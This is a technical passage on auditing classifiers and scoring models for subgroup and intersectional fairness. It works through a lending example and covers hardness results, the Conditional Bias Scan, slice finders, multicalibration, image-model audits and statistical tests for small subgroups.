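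4. The same equation works in reverse. If a learner finds a rule that is right 56 percent of the time, the people for whom it predicts refusal form a subgroup with a violation of 0.03.

Finding a certificate is thus equivalent to learning a rule that beats chance. The exact formula in step 2 comes from Hsu and colleagues. Kearns and colleagues instead use inequalities, which lose up to a factor of two in the size of the violation, and they state their theorem for models that approve exactly half of the people.

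The search is harder because the lender refuses only 20 percent of creditworthy applicants. The rule for women in B is right 74 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent if refusals were unrelated to membership in that group. But a rule that predicts approval for everyone is right 80 percent of the time, so a learner that only maximised accuracy would return that rule, which identifies no subgroup.

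The auditor can solve this by weighting each refused applicant by 0.8 and each approved applicant by 0.2, which gives the 200 refusals and the 800 approvals the same total weight. Predicting approval for everyone now scores 50 percent, and the rule for women in B scores 59 percent. The auditor can also use these weights to search for the worst-treated subgroup, by adding 0.8 for each refused member, subtracting 0.2 for each approved member and finding the subgroup with the highest total. For women in B, the total is 70 × 0.8 − 130 × 0.2 = 30, which is the number of extra refusals. The software of Kearns and colleagues weights individual records in the same way.

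*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) offers a measure that is easier to explain. It is the difference between a subgroup's share of one set of people and its share of another. Women in B make up 35 percent of the creditworthy people the lender refuses but only 16 percent of those it approves. Němeček and colleagues prove that the subgroup with the largest such difference always has the largest size-weighted violation, so an auditor can search with one measure and report the other.

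### How hard the search is

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Agnostic learning is believed to be intractable in the worst case, even for conjunctions and linear thresholds. Auditing is equivalent to agnostic learning, so under standard assumptions there are data distributions on which no polynomial-time algorithm can audit a model for either collection.

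Noise makes the search hard. If the lender refused all the members of one linear-threshold subgroup and nobody else, a standard algorithm would find that subgroup quickly. But real decisions depend largely on income, debts and other inputs that the auditor may not see. Even the best rule based on protected attributes will often mispredict those decisions, so the auditor is looking for a weak pattern among a huge number of candidate subgroups.

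These results concern the worst case, and real data may be much easier. The equivalence holds separately for each distribution, so any method that predicts a model's decisions well on a dataset can also audit the model on that dataset. Auditors can therefore search with ordinary tools such as logistic regression, boosting or neural networks, which often work but carry no guarantee. They can also search with scan statistics. Multicalibration, the corresponding requirement for scores, relies on the same kind of learner.

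A heuristic search gives much stronger evidence when it finds a subgroup with a violation than when it finds none. The auditor can confirm a violation by counting, regardless of how the search found the subgroup. But the largest violation found is only a lower bound on the largest that exists, so when a search finds none, the heuristic may have been too weak to find one.

Data is less of an obstacle than computing time. To estimate every subgroup's violation to within ε, an auditor of a fixed model needs a number of records roughly proportional to V/ε², where V is the VC dimension of the collection of subgroups. Halving ε therefore roughly quadruples the data needed. The VC dimension is the largest number of people that the subgroups can divide up in every possible way. For linear thresholds on d attributes, it equals d + 1, so moving from 10 to 20 yes-or-no attributes roughly doubles the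 data needed, even though it multiplies the number of possible conjunctions by more than a thousand.

This guarantee covers the size-weighted violation, which is much easier to estimate than the gap. An error of 0.005 in the violation means an error of 5 points in the gap if the subgroup makes up 10 percent of applicants, but 50 points if it makes up 1 percent. An auditor who wants to report gaps for many small subgroups needs far more data and must correct for the number of subgroups tested.

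Hsu and colleagues later studied whether the search is easier when the attributes follow independent bell curves (Gaussian distributions). They give a polynomial-time algorithm for linear-threshold subgroups whose boundary passes through the population average. It finds a subgroup whose gap is within any fixed error of the largest, but the data and running time it needs rise steeply as that error shrinks.

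The same researchers prove that when subgroups are defined by linear thresholds with any cutoff, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a useful approximation, or even reliably determine whether an unfair subgroup exists. Their proof assumes that a cryptographic problem called Learning With Errors is hard. The problem is to detect a hidden secret in many equations that contain small random errors. The proof constructs a model whose decisions alternate in narrow stripes along a secret direction. The model treats some subgroup unfairly, but an efficient algorithm that does not know the direction cannot distinguish its decisions from coin tosses, which would be fair to every subgroup.

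Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extend this hardness to the subgroups that the earlier algorithm can handle. They show that with d attributes, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a subgroup whose violation is within 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c) of the largest, for any c > 0. This is compatible with the earlier result because that algorithm achieves any fixed error, while the errors ruled out here shrink as d grows.

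The positive result has limited practical use so far. Sex and race do not follow bell curves, and a boundary through the population average always puts half of the people in the subgroup, so it cannot single out a minority. Hsu and colleagues consider conjunctions more natural for auditing but leave them to future work.

### How the heuristics perform

Kearns and colleagues tested their approach within the training method described earlier, which they treat as a game between the learner and the auditor. In each round, the learner chooses the model that minimises prediction error plus a penalty for unfairness to the subgroups found so far. The auditor then finds the subgroup with the largest violation, averaged over all the learner's models to date. The result is a random mixture of models. One version provably needs only a polynomial number of rounds to come close to the most accurate mixture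 that meets the tolerance, provided both players solve their search problems perfectly. The experiments use a simpler version that is only guaranteed to converge in the limit, and both players use linear regression as a heuristic for their searches.

The first experiment used the Communities and Crime dataset, which describes 1,994 US communities in the 1990s. The model predicted whether a community was among the 30 percent with the most violent crime, so always predicting "no" would be wrong 30 percent of the time. The learner could use all 122 features, while the auditor could use only 18 protected ones, mostly about residents' race and income and the racial makeup of the police. The auditor searched for linear-threshold subgroups whose false positive rate, the share of low-crime communities wrongly labelled high-crime, was unusually high or low.

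Most runs settled within about 8,000 rounds. The resulting models ranged from about 12 percent error with a violation of 0.025 to about 21 percent error with no detected violation, with many compromises in between. A violation of 0.025 could mean a 25-point gap in false positive rates for lower-crime communities that make up 10 percent of the data. Removing all detectable unfairness halved the model's advantage over always predicting "no".

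This experiment did not show whether gerrymandering is common in practice. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested this in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, using four datasets on violent crime, bar exam results, student performance and income. They trained some models to equalise false positive rates only across single attributes, then ran the subgroup auditor on them. On three of the four datasets, these models had much larger subgroup violations than models trained against the auditor. On the bar exam data, training for fairness on single attributes also achieved most of the subgroup fairness. Checking single attributes is therefore sometimes enough, but confirming this requires running the subgroup search.

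In the same study, reducing subgroup violations often raised error only slightly. On the crime data, the violation fell from 0.026 to below 0.005 while the error rose from 12 to 16 percent. On the student data, the violation fell to zero while the error rose by 2 points.

These violations are only the largest that a heuristic found, and it could have missed larger ones, so Kearns and colleagues checked it against a brute-force search. They limited the protected attributes in the crime data to the percentages of white and black residents and calculated the violation for 400 linear-threshold subgroups in every round. In the first round, the largest violation was 0.028, and 61 percent of the subgroups had violations above 0.02. The model wrongly labelled mostly white communities high-crime more often than mostly black ones. A few rounds later the bias reversed, and it kept alternating before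 it faded. After about 1,300 rounds, the largest violation was below 0.0028. The heuristic had not missed a large disparity, but a search over two attributes is a fairly easy test.

However, training on the income data had not settled after about 180,000 rounds. The researchers also measured everything on the training records instead of separate audit data. In *Genetic programming approaches to learning fair classifiers*, La Cava and Moore (2020) applied the same auditor to predictions for held-out records from the four datasets. Their alternative training methods, including a random search, performed well on these records, which suggests that the two-player game is not the only practical way to train for subgroup fairness.

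Němeček and colleagues found that the heuristic can miss serious violations on larger problems. They took five sets of California census records, treated the true outcomes as a model's decisions, and searched samples of 50,000 people with mixed-integer optimisation, which can prove that no better solution exists. The search found the provably worst subgroups among conjunctions. It reached its time limit without such a proof for linear thresholds, but it consistently found notably larger violations there than GerryFair, the software of Kearns and colleagues. GerryFair could therefore pass a model that is demonstrably unfair at the chosen tolerance.

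Hsu and colleagues warn that exact solvers can wrongly report that no solution exists, because they get some of their speed from numerical shortcuts and complex pruning rules. The auditor can check any subgroup that the solver returns, but has to trust the solver when it reports that no subgroup is treated worse.

### The objection from small subgroups

Weighting by size can hide severe mistreatment of a small group. Suppose the lender refuses all 10 creditworthy women over 70 in B who apply. Their violation is 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.004, about a quarter of the figure for all women in B. With a tolerance of 0.01, a subgroup can have a gap of up to 10 points if its creditworthy members make up 10 percent of applicants, up to 50 points if they make up 2 percent, and any gap if they make up less than 1 percent.

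Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that weighting violations by group size gives minorities less protection, although they are often most affected by discrimination. They give the example of a model that makes the favourable decision for 80 percent of a majority and 10 percent of a minority. The weighted violation is 0.175 if the minority is half of the population, 0.063 if it is a tenth and 0.007 if it is a hundredth, although its members fare equally badly in each case. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) and *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) make the same criticism.

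Foulds and colleagues propose a measure called differential fairness, which ignores size. It requires that, for every decision y and every pair of subgroups i and j,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | i) / P(Ŷ = y | j) ≤ e^ε

A smaller ε means a fairer model. Among the lender's creditworthy applicants, the largest ratio of refusal rates is between women and men in B. It is 35% / 5% = 7, so ε = ln 7 = 1.95. ε would be the same if B had 20 creditworthy women instead of 200 and the lender refused 7 of them.

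Supporters of weighting reply that it reflects what data can establish. Hsu and colleagues describe it as a concession, because estimates become less accurate as groups shrink. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that a subgroup of a few people may not provide conclusive evidence of bias, however large the gap, and *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* finds that as subgroups get smaller, the uncertainty eventually exceeds the disparity. Differential fairness has the same problem. Foulds and colleagues stabilise their estimates for small subgroups with a prior, an assumption about the rates made before seeing the data. According to Němeček and colleagues, this assumption determines the result when there are many protected attributes, making the measure uninformative.

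The reply convincingly explains what an auditor can prove, but it gives no reason to care less about small groups. In the weighted formula, one tolerance determines both how small a group the auditor may ignore and how large a gap is acceptable. An auditor can separate these decisions by setting a minimum size and searching for the largest unweighted gap among subgroups above it. For smaller groups, the auditor can report the raw counts, such as 10 refusals out of 10, and try to collect more records.

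## Subgroup scans, slice finders and calibration checks

The searches described so far compare each subgroup with the average applicant. The lender refuses creditworthy women in B 15 percentage points more often than that average. But it refuses only 10 percent of creditworthy women in A, so the gap between women in B and women in A is 25 points. Someone who alleges discrimination against B will usually care more about the 25-point gap, because it compares people who differ in group but not in sex.

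### Conditional Bias Scan

*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) presents the Conditional Bias Scan (CBS), a search based on this kind of comparison. CBS searches within one protected class, such as B, for the subgroup that fares worst relative to its counterpart outside the class. The auditor supplies each person's class membership, other attributes sorted into categories, the true outcome, and the model's score or decision. The auditor also chooses a separation or sufficiency criterion, and specifies the direction of bias so that the scan does not return a favoured subgroup by mistake.

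The scan first needs a null model, an estimate of how members of the class would fare if membership made no difference. It builds one from the people outside the class:

1. Fit a model that predicts membership of the class from the other attributes.
2. Give each person outside the class the weight p / (1 − p), where p is their predicted probability of membership. People who resemble members then count for more.
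3. With those weights, fit a second model that predicts the event of interest, here the refusal of a creditworthy applicant, for people outside the class.
4. Apply the second model to each member of the class to get an expected probability.

If sex is the only other attribute, the null model applies the refusal rates for creditworthy applicants in A, 10 percent for women and 30 percent for men, to creditworthy applicants in B. The expected refusals in B are therefore 20 women and 60 men, but the lender refused 70 women and 10 men.

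The scan then scores each subgroup S by how strongly its results depart from the null model. For yes-or-no events, the score is

F(S) = max over q of Σ [Iᵢ ln q − ln(1 − eᵢ + q eᵢ)]

where the sum covers everyone in S, Iᵢ is 1 if the lender refused person i and 0 if not, and eᵢ is that person's expected probability of refusal. The number q multiplies the odds of refusal for the whole subgroup, so q = 1 means no bias. F measures how much better the best q fits the data than q = 1 does. For creditworthy women in B, the best q is 4.85 and the score is 45.4. For B as a whole, the expected and actual refusals are both 80, so the best q is 1 and the score is zero. A subgroup of 20 women with 7 refusals would have the same q of 4.85 but a score of only 4.5, because the same gap is weaker evidence in a smaller group.

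A CBS subgroup can include several categories of each attribute, such as women who are either under 30 or over 60. An attribute with 20 categories therefore allows more than a million sets, but the scan needs to check at most 39. For any fixed q, the subgroup's score is the sum of its categories' contributions, so the best set contains exactly the categories with positive contributions. Each category's contribution changes sign at no more than two values of q, which leaves at most 2n − 1 candidate sets for n categories. The scan optimises one attribute at a time in this way, holding the others fixed, until the score stops rising. This procedure can get stuck on a subgroup that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so the scan then restarts from a random subgroup. An optional penalty for each included category favours subgroups that are easy to describe.

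The highest score among thousands of subgroups will look high even if the model is fair. To correct for this, CBS repeatedly shuffles the class labels at random, reruns the whole scan and records the highest score. A subgroup is significant at the 5 percent level if its score exceeds 95 percent of those recorded scores. Repeating the scan is slow. One scan of the COMPAS data with 150 restarts took about 90 seconds, so 1,000 shuffles would take about 25 hours if run one after another, and each protected class needs its own test. Shuffling also breaks any link between the class and the other attributes, although the null model allows such links. If members of the class differ sharply from everyone else, scores from the shuffled data may not match those that chance would produce.

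To measure detection power, Boxer and colleagues took the attributes of real COMPAS defendants, generated artificial outcomes and scores, and planted a bias in a randomly chosen subgroup. They made 100 such datasets for each experiment and measured how much the subgroup found by each method overlapped with the planted one. All four versions of CBS did better than GerryFair and Multiaccuracy Boost, a method that finds and corrects inaccurate scores. The other two methods approached CBS only when the bias affected the entire protected class. The test favoured CBS somewhat, because the planted subgroups had the form that CBS searches for and the researchers had to adapt the other methods to look for bias in one direction. The researchers also note that the designers of those methods wanted a search good enough to guide training, not necessarily the most accurate audit.

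The simulations also showed that the choice of criterion affects which subgroups are flagged. When the researchers raised a subgroup's true risk and its scores together, the scores stayed calibrated. The separation scans still flagged the subgroup, but the sufficiency scan for scores did not. An auditor who runs only a separation scan may therefore be detecting a difference in base rates.

In the real COMPAS data on 6,172 defendants, the scan for false positives found its largest racial disparity among Black men. Among men who were not rearrested within two years, COMPAS had rated 44 percent of Black defendants high-risk, compared with 19 percent of the others. For both sexes together, the figures were 42 and 20 percent, so restricting the comparison to men raised the gap from 22 to 25 percentage points. The sufficiency scans found no significant bias against Black defendants, which is consistent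 with the wider COMPAS dispute, where findings of bias depended on the fairness criterion used.

The findings on age were more surprising. Among men aged 25 or over with at most five prior offences whom COMPAS rated high-risk, 52 percent were arrested again, compared with 67 percent of younger men with similar records. Predictions were well calibrated between older and younger defendants overall, so comparing the two age groups would have missed this difference. The journal version, by Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2026), also reports statistically significant intersectional biases in a model trained on German Credit, a standard dataset of loan applicants.

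The reliability of CBS depends on the accuracy of its null model. One COMPAS scan gave a score of 31.2 to a subgroup of seven Native American men aged 25 or over, only one of whom had a new arrest. Such a small subgroup can score that high only if the null model predicted that nearly all of its members would reoffend. The model must have learned this from a handful of Native American women, including the two aged 25 or over, both of whom had new arrests. An auditor should therefore check the size of both the comparison group and the subgroup. The choice of attributes to hold fixed matters too, because fixing a proxy such as postcode can hide discrimination, as it can with conditional demographic parity.

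### Slice finders

Unlike CBS, slice finders do not require the auditor to name a protected class in advance. Engineers developed them to debug models by finding any combination of attribute values, called a slice, where a model does unusually badly. They take a table of attributes and a measure of error for each person, and return a ranked list of slices. Their main problem is that the number of combinations grows so fast that they have to rule out most of them without computing their errors.

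Slice Finder, a tool from 2019, starts with slices defined by a single attribute value. For each slice, it subtracts the average error outside from the average error inside, and divides the difference by the typical spread of errors to get an effect size. It reports slices whose effect size passes a threshold and whose difference is statistically significant, then adds further attribute values to the rest and tests again. On the lender's creditworthy applicants, with each refusal counted as an error, women, men, A and B all have an effect size of zero. Among pairs, women in B have an effect size of 0.44 and men in A have 0.35. With a threshold of 0.4, Slice Finder would report only women in B.

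This search order produces short, readable descriptions, but it goes no deeper once a slice qualifies. After reporting women in B, Slice Finder would not search inside that slice, so it would not single out the women over 70 from the earlier example, all of whom the lender refused.

SliceLine, from 2021, finds the best slices exactly, according to a score that balances error against size:

score = α (slice error / average error − 1) − (1 − α) (n / slice size − 1)

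Here n is the number of people in the data, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the error matters relative to size. With α = 0.95, women in B score 0.51 and men in A score 0.36. With α = 0.85, the scores are 0.04 and 0.08, so men in A rank first. Both slices have 30 excess refusals, and the data don't determine which is worse. An auditor who uses SliceLine should rerun it with several values of α.

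SliceLine saves time by calculating the highest score that any smaller slice within a given slice could reach. For example, the lender refused 10 of the 200 creditworthy men in B. If the auditor sets a minimum slice size of 50, no slice within this group can have a refusal rate above 10 / 50 = 20 percent, which is the overall average. None of these slices can have a positive score, so SliceLine can skip them all. It can skip fewer slices when the minimum size is lower, because small slices can have extreme error rates.

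DivExplorer, also from 2021, lists every slice above a minimum size and reports how far its error rate diverges from the overall rate. It uses the same search method that shops use to find products customers often buy together. Adding a condition can never make a slice larger, so once a slice falls below the minimum size, DivExplorer can skip all the narrower slices within it. It does not prune by error rate, because a slice with an average error rate can contain a slice with a much worse one, as the slice of women does in the lender example.

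DivExplorer also divides a slice's divergence among its attribute values. Each value's share is the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the values could be combined. For women in B, being a woman and being in B each account for 7.5 of the 15 points, although neither has any effect alone. This attribution describes a pattern in the decisions but does not establish what caused it. The usual difficulty with DivExplorer is that a low minimum size can produce thousands of slices, many covering nearly the same people.

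Slice finders generally need the auditor to divide continuous attributes into bands beforehand. If the lender mistreats women over 50 but one age band runs from 45 to 60, the result for that band will understate the disparity because it includes women under 50.

### Auditing scores for multicalibration

A slice finder can work with any measure of error, but calibration errors depend on the score as well as on the person. A lender's scores may be too high for a subgroup at 0.7 and too low for the same subgroup at 0.3, and the two errors can cancel out in the subgroup's average. Multicalibration requires approximate calibration at once in every subgroup of a large collection, where the subgroups may overlap. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, trace the term to a 2018 paper by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. In a common version, the scores are multicalibrated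 to within α if

|E[1(member of g) × 1(R in bin b) × (Y − R)]| ≤ α

for every subgroup g in the collection and every range of scores b. Each 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over everyone in the data. The quantity Y − R is a person's residual, the outcome minus the score.

Suppose the audit data contain 1,000 people with a score of 0.7, of whom 700 repay. The score looks perfectly calibrated overall, but 200 of these people belong to one subgroup, and only 110 of them repay.

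| People who score 0.7 | Number | Expected to repay | Repaid | Total residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 200 | 140 | 110 | −30 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 560 | 590 | +30 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 700 | 0 |

To find this violation, the auditor gives each person who repaid a residual of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and each person who defaulted a residual of −0.7. The subgroup's total is 110 × 0.3 − 90 × 0.7 = −30. The auditor computes this total for every pair of subgroup and score bin, then returns the pair whose total is furthest from zero. If these 1,000 people were the whole dataset, the violation would be 30 / 1,000 = 0.03. If there are too many subgroups to list, the auditor can instead train a model to predict residuals from attributes and scores, which is again a form of agnostic learning. Boxer and colleagues describe an earlier relative of CBS, called Bias Scan, that searches combinations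 of attribute values for the subgroup with the most miscalibrated scores.

The subgroup's average residual is −30 / 200 = −0.15, so the developer lowers its members' scores from 0.7 to 0.55, which matches their repayment rate. But the 800 people left at 0.7 repay 73.75 percent of the time, so the bin that had looked perfectly calibrated is now miscalibrated. A further correction raises their scores to 0.7375. Moving the subgroup may also upset the calibration at 0.55 if other people already had that score. The developer therefore reruns the audit and corrects the worst violation each time until none exceeds α.

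This process always ends, because each correction reduces the average squared error between score and outcome. If a subgroup's members in the bin make up a share s of the data and have an average residual r, the correction reduces that error by sr². A violation above α means that s|r| > α, so the reduction is greater than α². The average squared error starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so the process needs fewer than 1/α² corrections. With α = 0.01, that is fewer than 10,000, however many subgroups there are. In the example, the subgroup's correction reduces the total squared error from 54 to 49.5.

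More accurate scores can still harm the subgroup. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.65, it would refuse all 200 members after the correction, including the 110 who would have repaid. An auditor who reports a calibration failure should say whether the scores are too high or too low, because correcting scores that are too high can take loans away from the subgroup's members.

### Measuring the worst miscalibration

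Errors can cancel out in wide bins, while narrow bins contain few people, which makes their estimates noisy. Guy and colleagues avoid bins by sorting a subgroup's members by score and keeping a running total of their residuals. They find the range of scores over which this total rises or falls the most and divide the change by the number of people in the subgroup. The result, D, is 0.15 for the subgroup in the example.

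They then divide D by σ, the standard deviation that chance would produce in a calibrated subgroup of the same size with the same scores, and take the largest result over all subgroups. For the 200 people who score 0.7, σ is about 0.032, so D / σ is 4.6 and chance is a poor explanation. For a subgroup of 20 with the same gap, σ is about 0.10 and D / σ is only 1.5. Finally, they multiply by σ for the whole population to return the measure to a scale from 0 to 1. If the 1,000 people are the whole population, the subgroup of 200 gets 0.067 and the subgroup of 20 gets 0.021.

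This measure bears on the earlier dispute about small groups because it discounts them less than weighting by size would. Its weighting grows roughly with the square root of a subgroup's size, so cutting a subgroup to a tenth of its size reduces the measure to about a third rather than a tenth. Guy and colleagues found that the measure became noisy without an adjustment for noise, so some discount for small groups seems hard to avoid. The square-root discount is better justified than one in full proportion to size because it follows from how chance errors shrink as data accumulate.

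The same researchers also generate subgroups automatically. Their program picks an attribute at random, splits the population at the median of that attribute's distinct values and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until another split would leave too few people, typically about ten, and records every subgroup it produces. An auditor can test thousands of subgroups this way without specifying them in advance, but the random sample can miss the subgroup with the worst violation.

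### Multicalibration without a list of groups

In *MCGRAD*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) argue that few companies use multicalibration partly because it requires them to specify groups. Definitions of protected groups change, and the list becomes unmanageable when there are many attributes. MCGrad, the method they developed at Meta, needs only the names of the attributes to protect.

MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method that adds together many small trees, each correcting errors left by the previous ones. The trees take both the protected attributes and the model's current score as inputs, so a branch can select a subgroup within a score bin, such as women over 50 who score between 0.65 and 0.75. Reducing the prediction error pushes the average residual in each such branch toward zero.

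Because corrections can create new errors elsewhere, MCGrad feeds the corrected scores into another round of trees. It stops when another round would increase the error on held-out records, and leaves the model unchanged if the first round doesn't help. It also limits how finely a tree can divide people whose scores are close to 0 or 1. Without this limit, a branch that happened to contain only defaulters could push their scores to zero.

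Hundreds of models at Meta use MCGrad, and together they make more than a million predictions per second. In live experiments, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a common method that applies one correction curve to everybody's score, on 24 of 27 models. In a separate comparison of more than 120 models, it reduced log loss, a measure of prediction error, in 88.7 percent of cases and expected calibration error in 86 percent. These results should reassure developers who fear that multicalibration will reduce accuracy. They are weaker evidence about fairness, because overall accuracy can improve while a small subgroup's scores stay wrong. MCGrad also produces a corrected model instead of an unfairness certificate, so an auditor still has to find out whose scores changed.

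A test that needs no list of groups can also check image models. Dominique, Lam and colleagues applied one to the winning model in a 2020 skin cancer detection competition in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (2025). They trained a set of models to predict its errors from age, sex, lesion site, hospital and image features. For patients outside the training records, they multiplied each predicted error by the actual error and summed the products. If the scores are calibrated, the actual errors are due to chance, so the sum should stay near zero.

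On 10,982 images, the winning model had an AUC of 0.949, and its AUCs for men and women did not differ significantly in either age band. An audit of discriminative ability alone would have passed it. The calibration test showed that the model overestimated risk for some patients and underestimated it for others, and that age was the most important factor apart from the score itself. However, the researchers set the tolerance for miscalibration to zero, so with enough data, even a trivial error would cause a model to fail. The test also ranks the attributes involved but does not identify a specific subgroup, so the auditor must then compare age bands.

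A search cannot find a disparity in a group that is missing from the audit data, so Dominique and colleagues could say little about dark skin. Their other dataset recorded skin type on a six-point scale, but only 22 of its 603 images came from patients with type IV and none from types V or VI, the darkest.

### Subgroups in images

Loan applications already list attributes such as age, but someone has to label photographs for skin tone or lighting before an auditor can search over those attributes. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru labeled faces by skin tone in Gender Shades (2018), which tested three commercial gender classifiers. They assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries so that the test set would include enough dark-skinned faces. The classifiers made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7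 percent, compared with at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. The study did not group the photographs by lighting or other shooting conditions.

*CIFA* (Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues, 2026) adds visual conditions, such as lighting and image quality, to a demographic audit. It estimates lighting from an image's brightness and quality from its sharpness, then sorts each into low, medium and high. For one dataset, it instead uses existing labels such as blur, glasses and hats. It computes accuracy for demographic groups, visual conditions and combinations of the two, then ranks the combinations that have enough images. The researchers tested two standard image models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, which they trained to classify gender on three collections of faces.

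| Dataset and model | Overall accuracy | Worst visual condition | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, ResNet-50 | 92.8% | 83.4% (low quality) | 71.7% |
| FairFace, ViT-B/16 | 93.0% | 87.9% (low quality) | 71.4% |
| UTKFace, ResNet-50 | 92.3% | 86.6% (bright light) | 65.9% |
| UTKFace, ViT-B/16 | 93.7% | 90.7% (bright light) | 74.2% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 98.9% | 89.3% (blur) | 91.4% |
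| CelebA, ViT-B/16 | 98.7% | 92.8% (glasses) | 90.6% |

The largest gap between overall accuracy and the worst combination is 26.4 points, for ResNet-50 on UTKFace. Chance probably accounts for part of it. The worst combination's accuracy, 65.91 percent, matches 29 correct answers out of 44, and a group that small has a margin of error of about 14 points in either direction. Choosing the worst of many small groups exaggerates the gap further. On CelebA, ResNet-50 is less accurate on blurry images as a whole than on the worst combination listed, so the ranking must have left out at least one worse group, perhaps because it was too small to be included.

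Aslam and colleagues then retrained the models with several standard remedies and repeated the audit with the same group definitions. No remedy worked best everywhere, and some made the results worse. Varying the lighting and quality of training images while showing the model more examples from rare groups lowered ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on FairFace from 71.7 to 68.6 percent. Group DRO, which trains a model to do as well as possible on its worst group, narrowed the same model's UTKFace gap the most, from 26.4 to 16.7 points, but almost 3 points of that reduction came from lower overall accuracy. Auditors checking a repair should therefore look at the worst group's accuracy as well as the gap.

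The gap also mixes the effect of bad conditions with unequal treatment. A model that misreads everyone's blurry photographs is unreliable, but it treats groups differently only if blur increases its errors more for some groups than for others. CBS suggests comparing one group's blurry photographs with other people's equally blurry ones instead.

Such comparisons need many images of rare combinations of attributes, which few collections contain. In *Scalable Intersectional Bias Auditing in Vision-Language Models through Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Bin, Choi and colleagues propose generating the missing images to audit models that handle both images and text. They combine diffusion models with a software-testing technique that samples combinations of attributes systematically instead of trying them all. The generated images could fill gaps in photograph collections, provided the auditor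 checks that the image generator does not add its own stereotypes.

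## Telling real disparities from sampling noise

The lender approved 56 percent of applicants in A and 44 percent in B. A different 2,000 applicants would have produced a slightly different gap even with the same model, so the auditor must estimate how much of the 12-point gap could be due to chance. A standard test works for two large groups that the auditor chose in advance. The problem is harder for small subgroups, and harder still for subgroups found by searching for large gaps.

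### One gap between two groups

The pooled z-test starts by assuming that both groups have the same true selection rate. The best estimate of that shared rate is 1,000 approvals out of 2,000 applicants, or p = 0.5. The test then divides the observed gap by its standard error, which is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce:

z = (0.56 − 0.44) / √(p(1 − p)(1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.12 / 0.0224 ≈ 5.4

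If the true rates were equal, z would lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95 percent of the time. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large under that assumption, is less than one in ten million, so the auditor can rule out chance.

A confidence interval also shows how large the true gap could be. The lender's 95 percent interval runs from 7.6 to 16.4 points. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) derives such intervals for the gap between a subgroup and everyone else, and extends them to equal opportunity and to ratios of selection rates. The lender's impact ratio of 0.786 has an interval from about 0.72 to 0.86. The auditor can therefore be confident that the lender approves B less often, but not that the true ratio is below the four-fifths threshold.

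### How small a subgroup can reveal a disparity

The lender refused 70 of the 200 creditworthy women in B, or 35 percent. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 200), about 7 points, so the true rate probably lies between 28 and 42 percent. That whole range is well above the 20 percent refusal rate for all creditworthy applicants. If B had only 20 such women and the lender refused 7 of them, the rate would still be 35 percent, but the margin would be 21 points. The interval would run from 14 to 56 percent, which includes 20 percent, so the auditor could not rule out equal treatment.

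This formula breaks down in very small groups. The lender refused all 10 creditworthy women over 70 in B, which gives a margin of zero, but ten people are too few to establish a rate of exactly 100 percent. To avoid this problem, Ferrara and colleagues count the people refused and approved inside and outside the subgroup, and switch to a Bayesian method if any of the four counts is below 30. The method starts with a flat prior, which favours no particular rates, and updates it with the counts. It then draws many plausible sets of rates, calculates the gap for each and keeps the middle 95 percent. For the ten women, it puts the refusal rate between 72 and nearly 100 percent, so even ten people can be enough to detect an extreme disparity.

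Ferrara and colleagues also calculated the smallest disparity an audit can detect in a subgroup of a given size, which depends on the model's overall refusal rate. If the model refuses 30 percent of everyone, a subgroup of 10 needs at least 6 refusals for the disparity to be significant at the 5 percent level. It needs 8 if the overall rate is 40 percent and 9 if the rate is 50 percent, as it is for the lender's applicants as a whole. If the model refuses 90 percent of everyone, no subgroup of fewer than 35 people can provide significant evidence of mistreatment, even if the model refuses all of them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a thesis from 2026, calls this range of sizes the "no-power zone". Audits of highly selective decisions, such as hiring for a popular job, are the most affected, because a long run of rejections is unsurprising when nearly everyone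 is rejected.

These limits apply to the observed disparity, and a subgroup has to be larger still for an auditor to detect a true disparity reliably. Suppose 20 creditworthy women each have a 35 percent chance of refusal, compared with 20 percent for creditworthy applicants generally. In a one-sided test, which looks only for excess refusals, significance at the 5 percent level requires at least 8 refusals, which would happen only 40 percent of the time. With 60 women, the chance of detecting the disparity would be above 80 percent. A non-significant result for a small subgroup is therefore weak evidence that the model treats that subgroup fairly.

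Many audits skip such tests and compare the measured gap with a fixed threshold. Ferrara and colleagues compared a 10-point threshold with their own method on COMPAS and the Adult census data, using 20 random train-test splits. For one small COMPAS subgroup, the gap exceeded the threshold in about half of the splits, while their method gave the same result every time. On the Adult data, the threshold missed a smaller but statistically significant gap in a large subgroup. The comparison shows that the tests are more consistent than the threshold, but not that they are more accurate, because nobody knows which subgroups these models truly disadvantage.

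### Gaps that are real but tolerable

With enough data, even trivial gaps become significant. If the lender had a million applicants in each group, a difference of 0.2 points in approval rates would pass the z-test easily. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, therefore test whether a disparity is larger than an auditor is willing to accept. If ε is the true disparity in a direction specified beforehand and ε₀ is the tolerance, the two hypotheses are

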